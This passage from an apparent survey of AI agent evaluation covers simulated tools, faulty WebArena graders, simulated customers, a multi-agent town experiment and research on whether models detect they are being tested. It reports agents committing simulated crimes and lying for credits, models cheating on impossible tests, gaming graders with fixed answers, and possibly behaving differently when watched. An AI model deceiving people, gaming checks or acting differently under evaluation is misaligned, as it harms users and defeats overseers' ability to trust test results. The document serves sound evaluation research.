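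Simulators that rely only on a prompt also have trouble staying consistent. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) identifies invented records as their main fault. If the simulator makes up a $40 payment when the agent asks for a list of transactions, the agent may refund it, and every later reply has to account for a refund of a payment that never existed. The paper's solution is to keep an explicit record of the simulated world. This record contains only facts that were there at the start or that a tool with permission to change things created, and every reply must agree with it.

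A language model usually maintains this record, so the record can also contain errors. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), the rate of invented tool output rose from 1.33% to 3.61% when a weaker model kept the record. It also rose when the researchers removed facts from the scenario description, because the simulator had to make up the missing facts. Writing a complete scenario is therefore part of building the tool. Long tasks are even harder to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests simulators instead of agents, cites earlier work in which language models predicted the results of running programs less accurately as the number of linked changes grew.

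An invented reply can also be consistent with everything before it and still differ from what the real tool would return. To measure this, *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructed the state of each real tool just before a recorded call and started the simulated tool from that state, so that any difference in the replies came from the simulation and not from different data. A simple baseline scored only 53.3%, where 100% is perfect. It often rejected valid requests because of restrictions it had invented, and it gave generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. Agents use error messages to decide what to try next, so vague ones can make a capable agent look incapable. The benchmark's own simulated tools, which run as programs instead of generating free-form replies, did much better.

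Some differences between a simulated tool and the real one don't matter. A simulated weather service doesn't need to return today's actual temperature, and the grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) allow real-time numbers to vary within reason. The instructions are stricter about other behavior, such as whether page numbers advance correctly and whether searches that should find nothing return no results.

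*Gecko* (2026) measured how much simulated tool replies affect the final grade. A language model judging whether agents had completed their tasks recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real, but 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. On that benchmark, simulated replies would make an agent look slightly less successful than it was. This bias is small for a general score, but would be large for an agent that fails only 2% of the time.

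### Recorded replies

Recorded replies have realistic detail because they came from real tools, but they cover only requests that someone has already made. *ParaAgent* (2026) combines recordings with the other two methods in an environment for training agents. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the agent has filled in the required values, and sometimes inject a network failure. The environment then returns a stored reply if it has one. Otherwise, a language model trained on 241,949 real requests and replies writes a new one. The environment stores this reply too, which saves computing and keeps the answers to repeated requests the same.

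A store like this must reflect what the agent has done since a reply was saved. If the agent asks for an account balance, makes a payment and asks again, the first reply is real but out of date.

### OpenAI's tool simulator for coding agents

Keeping replies up to date is especially hard for coding agents, since one run may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, internal services and network resources. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues encountered this problem when they replayed past conversations with an unreleased model to forecast its behaviour (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI, June 2026). Their largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one.

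They faced a dilemma with coding agents. Rebuilding every outside system as it had been at the time is often impractical, but an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the very damage that the test should predict. They therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools and gave it four aids:

- **The original conversation.** The simulator can see what happened when an earlier model did the same work. If the new model makes an identical call, it can get the identical result, and if it makes a similar call, the simulator can adapt the old result. This also reproduces temporary faults such as a lost connection, which are important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
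- **The codebase as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a container with the right version of the code, including files that the user had not yet added to the version history. If a command needs no network or other outside system, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool replies.** These come from other conversations and show what a particular tool's replies normally look like.
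- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, but it cannot change anything. The agent under test has no such access.

With these aids, the simulator has to invent much less. If the agent runs the project's tests, for example, the container can produce the actual result.

Williams and colleagues tried this on roughly 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by company employees, sampled from runs for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had written the original runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote new continuations using the simulated tools. The researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one.

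The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. The researchers also tested aids separately, and each seemed to help on its own and add to the benefit of the others.

This percentage is called the *realism win rate*. Its best possible value is 50%, because a judge who could not tell simulated runs from real ones would have to guess, and would choose the simulated run half the time. A rate of 80% would be worse, because it would mean that the two kinds of run differ in some way the judge misread. Anyone who knew this could identify the real run 80% of the time by reversing the judge's choices.

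A weak judge would also score near 50%, so that rate does not prove that the simulation is perfect. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having agents improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, over eight rounds. But the simulator and judge still used the same model, which may miss the kinds of mistake it makes. The average could also be near 50% if the judge almost always identified some simulated runs correctly but rated others as more realistic than the real ones. The two continuations also came from different models, so GPT-5.5's style may have affected the judge's choices as well as the tool replies did.

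Comparing an agent's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in real use is a more direct check. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own past runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use.

The original conversation helps less when the new model takes a different path. If the earlier model fixed a bug by editing one file and the new model rewrites a different one, the recorded test results describe code that doesn't exist in the new run. The container can still run the tests on the new code, but it cannot reproduce how a colleague's service would have responded to a request the earlier model never made. Read-only access to the service may help, though the service may have changed since. If the request would have altered something, the simulator has to invent the result.

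Even small differences add up over a long run. If a new model had a 98% chance of repeating each of the earlier model's calls, it would have only a 13% chance of following the same path for 100 calls (0.98<sup>100</sup>). The simulation has the least data to draw on when the new model does something the earlier model never did, and this is the behaviour a developer needs to know about before release.

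### Broken tasks, drifting state and faulty graders

When an agent fails, the fault may lie in the environment. Several teams have checked WebArena for such faults, and they found many.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, examined the automatic grader on 165 tasks from WebArena. They ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations, with 15 or 25 steps per task and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. People then reviewed every run the grader had marked as a failure, using the state of the site and screenshots as evidence.

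| Configuration | Successes according to the grader | Successes after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The grader had wrongly rejected between 9 and 14 runs in each configuration, which lowered the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These runs made up between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes that people confirmed. The grader often rejected correct answers because of their format or failed to detect changes that the agent had made to a site.

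These errors also affect comparisons. When the agent worked without guidance, the grader recorded six fewer successes with a limit of 25 steps than with 15, but human review reduced the difference to one. The grader's bias differed between the two configurations, so it did not cancel out. With only 165 tasks, some of this variation may be due to chance.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Graders can also accept wrong answers. Many WebArena tasks count an answer as correct if it contains the expected text anywhere. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that one long, fixed answer containing many common numbers and words can pass a range of these tasks without the agent doing any of them. The paper also reports that a benchmark of machine-learning competitions did not record a failure when the grading program crashed.

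*Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's text matching with the majority verdict of five judges, all based on GPT-4.1. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but five copies of one model will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement is probably smaller. *REAL*, a benchmark of copied websites, uses a program to check the state of the site when the agent had to change something. It uses a model with written marking criteria only when the agent had to find information, which a program would have trouble checking.

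The tasks can also be faulty. *WebChoreArena* examined 229 of the 684 WebArena tasks, all of which three different agents had failed. It found 134 faulty tasks, 75 with errors such as an ambiguous description and 59 with grading problems. This is about a fifth of the 684, so even a perfect agent might score only around 80%. The true share could be higher, because the review left out any task that at least one agent had passed.

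Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent recognises that it cannot do what the user wants. The right answer to these is "N/A". But when a task becomes impossible by accident, an agent that honestly reports the problem gets no credit. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, but had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the necessary copy of Wikipedia was no longer available to download. It also dropped questions from a benchmark of live websites when the page with the answer had changed or become inaccessible.

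State can also drift within a test. Zhou and colleagues note that many WebArena tasks only require the agent to read information, so the tester doesn't have to reset the site after each one. This saves time but assumes that the agent does only what the task requires. A confused agent might post a comment or delete a product while looking for a price, and the next agent would then start with an altered site.

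A tester can find many faults in an environment before testing any agent. A person can complete every task by hand, and if the grader rejects any of the results, the task or the grader is wrong. If the grader accepts an empty answer, or the same answer to every task, it is too lenient. Comparing the database before and after each read-only task shows whether the run changed data that the next run would inherit.

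## Simulating the people and other agents in the test

Many agents have to deal with people as well as websites and tools. A test of a customer-service agent needs a customer who explains a problem, answers questions and sometimes loses patience. Testers usually use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. Some fill a whole simulated town with agents.

### How a user simulator works

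*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task begins with a written instruction that the agent cannot see. In one, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also gives her a persona: she is in debt, sad and "very brief".

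The simulator and the agent then take turns. Before each message, the simulator reads its instruction and the conversation so far. It cannot see the agent's tool calls, just as a caller cannot see a clerk's screen. The agent has to find out what Mei wants by asking. The simulator ends the conversation by writing a fixed stop marker when it judges that the request is settled. A program then checks whether the final database matches the single correct outcome, here a return of the bottle, and whether the agent told Mei both amounts.

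This grading works only if each instruction leads to one correct outcome. If the outcome depended on a payment method that the instruction didn't specify, the simulator might choose a different one each time, and a faultless agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote unclear instructions. This gives the tester a great deal of control, but it leaves out customers who are unsure what they want.

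The simulator can also be used to measure consistency, because its wording changes from run to run while the task stays the same. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, the 25% would have been about 2% (0.61<sup>8</sup>), so the agent must have completed some tasks reliably and rarely completed others.

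### People compared with 31 simulators

A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well simulators imitate people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they had 451 adults in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

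One participant wanted to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, this person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. The overall figures show the same contrast:

| Share of the customer's turns that… | People | GPT-4o |
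|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The last row reflects how cooperative the simulators were. When the agent found the wrong flight reservation, one person twice answered "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and offered the agent something else to do in the meantime.

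The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient. A company that relied on that simulator would underestimate its agent's failures by about two-fifths. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

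The team also combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. Different groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The stronger models released since then may not score higher, because general ability did not reliably predict the score outside OpenAI's GPT series.

The researchers tried to make the simulator act more like a person by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Across 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. However, expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

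The human conversations are not a perfect standard either. Participants pursued goals the researchers gave them and had none of their own money at stake. A language model then screened out conversations where it rated the participant's effort to follow the instructions as too low. Some real customers misread things and give up, so the gap between simulated and real customers may be larger than the study found.

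Participants also often disagreed with the automatic grade. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grading program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry in the database, but some of the tasks were also faulty. *ARGUS* (2026), a later study of simulators, uses a corrected version of the benchmark called τ³-Bench.

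Simulators don't always make a task easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with 39.0% of American participants. On tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. The second gap is weaker evidence, because an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked, and the agent might have done better in new simulated runs too.

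The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects the agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's score across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

The participants at Carnegie Mellon could be curt, but their instructions set their goals, so they could not lose interest in the flight they were supposed to book. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) therefore distinguishes *communicative fidelity*, talking like a real customer, from *decision fidelity*, making decisions like one.

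To measure decision fidelity, Chen used the records of a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent had talked with parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen took 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, the simulator received the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then assigned both this message and the customer's real one to a stage, from resisting (0) through considering (3) to deciding to buy (4).

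| Stage of the message | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual non-buyers: deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Eventual buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Eventual buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

One real customer wrote "Busy", but the simulated one asked "How much?" On average, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 of a stage too close to a purchase, and buyers only 0.09. Chen's conclusion that it reproduces buyers almost exactly is true of the average, but the table shows that it also made buyers spend too much time considering.

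The error was largest after sales pressure. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers' replies were in the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Training a sales agent against this simulator would therefore reward it for pitching when real customers were about to leave.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, or not reply at all. The average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04 of a stage. But the simulator now made every customer more resistant, so its error was +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. The gap between the two groups' errors hardly changed, going from 0.304 to 0.285. Chen attributes this to developers training models to be helpful and engaged, on data with few examples of people losing interest. The simulator can act reluctant when told to, but it can't identify which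 customers should be reluctant.

However, even an ideal simulator would show some difference between the groups. Suppose that after a certain conversation, half of real customers ask about the price and half say they are busy, and the busy ones rarely buy. The simulator is given only the conversation, which does not reveal which kind of customer it is playing. If it asks about the price half the time, it matches customers as a whole, but it will look too keen compared with those who left and too reluctant compared with those who paid. Chen found this pattern after changing the instructions.

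Chen's sample also had a much higher share of buyers than the full set of conversations. Weighting the errors by the real proportions (28% buyers and 72% non-buyers) gives an average error of about +0.31 without permission to leave and +0.02 with it. The permission may therefore have helped more than Chen suggests. But a correct average doesn't show that the simulator becomes reluctant at the right moments, which a test of sales tactics requires.

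Another approach is to train the simulator on real customers. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trained a small model on more than 8,000 annotated sales conversations because ordinary assistants, when playing customers, gave long, formal answers and sometimes slipped into the seller's role. This should improve how the simulator talks, but researchers would need a comparison like Chen's to find out whether it also leaves when real customers would.

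### Towns full of agents

A customer-service test involves two parties and usually lasts minutes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days to look for behaviour that develops slowly or spreads from one agent to another.

The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have over 120 tools, many of which work only in particular places. The weather follows New York's, and agents can read real news and search the internet. Each agent keeps a log of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and it needs credits to recharge. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves the credits. They can also propose laws, which pass with 70% of the vote.

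Akkil and colleagues created five such worlds with the same ten roles, rules and starting conditions. Four each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The researchers counted successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, gives the totals for the single-model worlds:

| World | Recorded crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
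|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 3 |

The Gemini and Grok groups each committed roughly 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was far higher because the Grok agents were all dead within about four days. The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, a Claude agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none.

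The number of crimes in the mixed world is uncertain. IFLScience quotes the team as giving 352, while the paper lists 237, of which two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira committed 216. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arson attacks, 28 in one place and 56 in another.

The agents' instructions make it harder to treat any of these counts as a forecast. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, then added that physical violence was criminal. The role description for the "conflict mediator" recommended physical confrontations. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". In an experiment with people, such cues about the expected behavior would be called demand characteristics. The Claude agents received the same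 instructions and committed no crimes, so the wording did not make crime inevitable. But the differences between models may partly reflect how willing each is to play a violent character, and few businesses would ask an agent to do that.

The sample is also very small. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each and make no statistical claims about which model is safer. Ten agents in one town do not provide ten independent results, because they react to one another. In the Grok world, one punch immediately provoked another, and threats and a theft followed within about 75 minutes.

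Akkil and colleagues also suggest that agents pick up the norms of those around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok world but 0.4% in the mixed one. However, Grok ran only three of the ten agents in the mixed world, and none was the conflict mediator, so differences in roles could explain some of the drop. One Claude agent committed no crimes in the all-Claude world, but its counterpart in the mixed world stole from Flora twice after Flora burned down its home, which a test with a single agent could not have revealed.

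Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* quotes two outside experts who urge similar caution. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University considers Emergence World a way to explore what could happen, not a direct forecast. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway AI warns against drawing strong conclusions from single runs.

A tightly controlled experiment has the opposite strengths. *τ²-Bench* (2025) involves only two parties, a phone company's support agent and a simulated customer, but both have tools that act on the same system. The customer can do only what its tools allow, which makes its behaviour more predictable. A tester can repeat the same fault many times, then give the agent the customer's tools as well. If the agent then solves more cases, it was having trouble guiding the customer, not finding the fault. A tester can't trace Flora's fires to a cause this way,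 because they followed days of events that happened only once. However, a phone repair between two parties is too short for a feud to develop.

Researchers could bring some of this control into the town. To test whether bad neighbours corrupt an agent, they could switch off the live news (the platform allows this), keep every role fixed and change only the model behind Flora. They would need to run each version perhaps 20 times.

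### Checking simulated people against real ones

In the Hindustan Times article *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes comparing a simulator with real conversations from the same product that the simulator's builders did not use. The first check is whether simulated customers hang up, omit order numbers and push back as often as real ones. The second is whether they react to the agent as real customers do, for instance by giving up when it asks for the same information twice. The third is whether, when two versions of an agent are compared, the same version does better in simulation and in real conversations. The records of real conversations must include dropped calls and chats that customers abandoned after one message, or the comparison will leave out the people who are hardest to simulate.

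A simulator that passes only the third check has relative validity, which is enough for choosing between those two versions. But passing with one pair of agents does not guarantee that it will rank the next pair correctly. Chen's simulated customers might correctly rank two patient sales agents and still wrongly prefer a pushy one to both.

A team with no records of its own can start with records from other teams. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) evaluates new simulators against 483 of the human conversations from Carnegie Mellon. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, so these conversations are a poor guide to how customers in India, for example, will behave.

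Evaluators should also break down results by type of user. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in this age group spoke AAVE. Simulated customers also matched AAVE speakers less closely, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

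The Carnegie Mellon team recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. At a success rate of 63.6%, 100 independent human conversations give a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a simulator that inflates the score by 14 points. But splitting those 100 conversations evenly among four types of user gives a standard error of about 13.6 points for the difference between any two types, which is larger than the 11-point gap between the dialects. Testers who want results for each type of user therefore have to recruit enough people of each type from the start.

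## Measuring whether the agent can tell that it is being tested

An agent may recognise a test from a simulated customer who thanks it in every message, or from a tool whose error messages are oddly vague. This evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

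A model can recognise a test without acting on it. Most research has measured recognition, either by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, asking the model whether it is being tested, examining its internal activations, or having a judge compare the test with real use. These methods often give different results because each misses something.

### What models write and what they answer when asked

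Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in it they sometimes remark that the situation looks like a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted such remarks for the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which used simulated scenarios where models worked as research assistants inside an AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often then treated the situation as real.

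A model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in these scenarios, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, and it writes little text while using tools. Even when researchers can read all of a model's reasoning, fewer mentions of testing do not necessarily mean less awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the institute's figures for two successive models. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%, a drop of about four-fifths. When the institute asked the models afterwards, however, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

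The count also depends on which versions of a conversation the researchers include. In the institute's scenarios, another model simulated the user and the tools, and it could rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the agent became suspicious. The final versions therefore contained fewer remarks about tests than the discarded ones, so Souly and colleagues separately report the result for the final version, the average over all versions, and whether a remark appeared in any version.

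Asking the model directly whether it is being tested avoids relying on it to mention this unprompted, but the question itself introduces the idea of a test. The answer therefore shows whether the model can recognise a test when it looks for one, not whether it did so while working. The model could also answer dishonestly, a possibility that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. If it does answer honestly, they regard its success as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted.

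Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it does not change if being asked about testing raises a model's ratings equally for every transcript, but it can still mislead if the ratings rise mainly for ambiguous ones.

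The wording of the question can greatly change the result. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the likely motive for the exchange, but it classified at least 89% of the same transcripts as tests when asked where the exchange had come from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark task can also be useful work. For each model, Li and colleagues therefore selected the questions that worked best on a separate set of transcripts, up to five from a pool of 20.

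Li and colleagues also found that the ratings depended on which model had written the real transcripts. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The writing model explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, though it should have explained none. A tester who compares test transcripts from GPT models with real conversations from Claude would therefore partly be measuring the difference in their styles. They recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge.

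### Real conversations mistaken for tests

In their June 2026 study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with replays, in which only the final reply was new, and with traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Other copies searched the reasoning for statements that the conversation was an alignment test, and for *metagaming* (reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or grading the model).

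| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The model recognised almost every traditional test, but its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The capability tests also show that a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it can't recognise a test. GPT-5.2 correctly never described them as alignment tests, but it identified nearly all of them as tests when asked.

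It also classified about 16,000 of the 300,000 real conversations as tests. Most of those that the researchers inspected involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Classifying the first kind as tests is reasonable, because those users were testing the model, although not on the developer's behalf.

Mistaking real conversations for tests matters because real conversations vastly outnumber tests once a model is in use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a developer's test, and the model flags 99% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations. Fewer than 2% of flagged conversations will be tests. Real use therefore includes some mistaken suspicion, and a tester should aim to match that rate rather than eliminate suspicion. The mistake is more dangerous when an agent thinks the real internet is a simulation, because it may then ignore the damage it is doing.

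The replays came close to the real rate partly because everything before the final reply is a real conversation, so most of the classifier's input is authentic text. The comparison covers only ChatGPT conversations without attached files, not long coding tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI acknowledges in a later post, *How we measure alignment*, that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that a replay is artificial, even when the task comes from real use.

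### Reading a model's internal activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing text. If these activations differ consistently between tests and real use, researchers may be able to detect that the model recognizes a test even when its output doesn't show it. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling each model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in activations. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along the direction of this difference. In the best layer of each model, this score separated the prompts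 of an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

The internal score was also a poor guide to which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a direction chosen at random. Because the models rarely mentioned tests, the correlation could not have been high. If 5% of responses contain a mention, even perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of about 0.38. For the model that mentioned a test in 0.17% of responses, the maximum is about 0.07. The result shows that neither measure can replace the other, but it does not show that models recognise tests without mentioning them. The internal score may also reflect the difference in style between benchmark questions and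 ordinary chat, which a model could represent without drawing any conclusion about its situation.

To check whether such methods detect recognition, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, and to 0.1% when it was told in the instructions that this was not an evaluation.

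They then used three kinds of method to predict the sign from the model's activations before the sign appeared. The methods had no information about what the sign meant. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and on one dataset none did significantly better than guessing. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods are not reliable, even though this model reacts to conspicuous clues.

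The sign is an imperfect label, however. The trained model used it in only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, while the original model had mentioned in 14% of its answers that someone might be testing its intentions. The trained model mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether the methods could detect suspicion of a safety test, which is more likely to affect how an agent behaves.

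Whether a model mentions that it thinks it is being tested may also depend on whether it has a chance to reason. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* examined models that researchers had trained to add a particular feature to their code when they took a task for a test. When the models added the feature, they nearly always also said that they thought the task was a test. They left this unsaid much more often when told to answer immediately, without reasoning.

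### Comparing coding audits with real transcripts

Williams and colleagues checked their tool simulator with the realism win rate, which is how often a judge mistakes a test transcript for the real one. The best possible value is 50%. This measure doesn't depend on what the model says about its own situation.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger applied this measure to Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. In Petri, an auditor model writes the agent's system prompt, defines its tools, plays the user and invents the tools' replies. Because the auditor normally makes all this up, it can leave many clues that the agent is being tested. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

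They tested this on five scenarios designed to tempt a coding agent to cheat. In each, the user asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug in a program and told it not to change the program's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The auditor ran each scenario ten times. A judge, also based on Sonnet 4.5, then compared every transcript with 25 real ones from Kissane's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

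The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% without the library to 32.8% with it. The rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference to cheating. With 50 audits in each condition and a cheating rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points (√(2 × 0.25/50)), so a change in the rate would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant. The improved audits were also still fairly easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain about its situation, and perhaps no audit in this experiment made it certain that the work was real.

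They preferred to compare transcripts in pairs because ratings of single transcripts were misleading. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of single transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. A judge choosing between two transcripts cannot call both tests, so a general tendency to label transcripts as tests affects the result less.

The win rate depends heavily on the real transcripts used for comparison. If they contain only routine work, a judge can identify the test by picking the more dramatic transcript. The win rate also varies with the judge. A low rate does not prove that the agent noticed it was being tested, because the judge reads the complete transcript beside a real one and knows that one of the two is a test. The agent has to work this out partway through a task, with nothing to compare it with.

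### Clues from the task and clues from the environment

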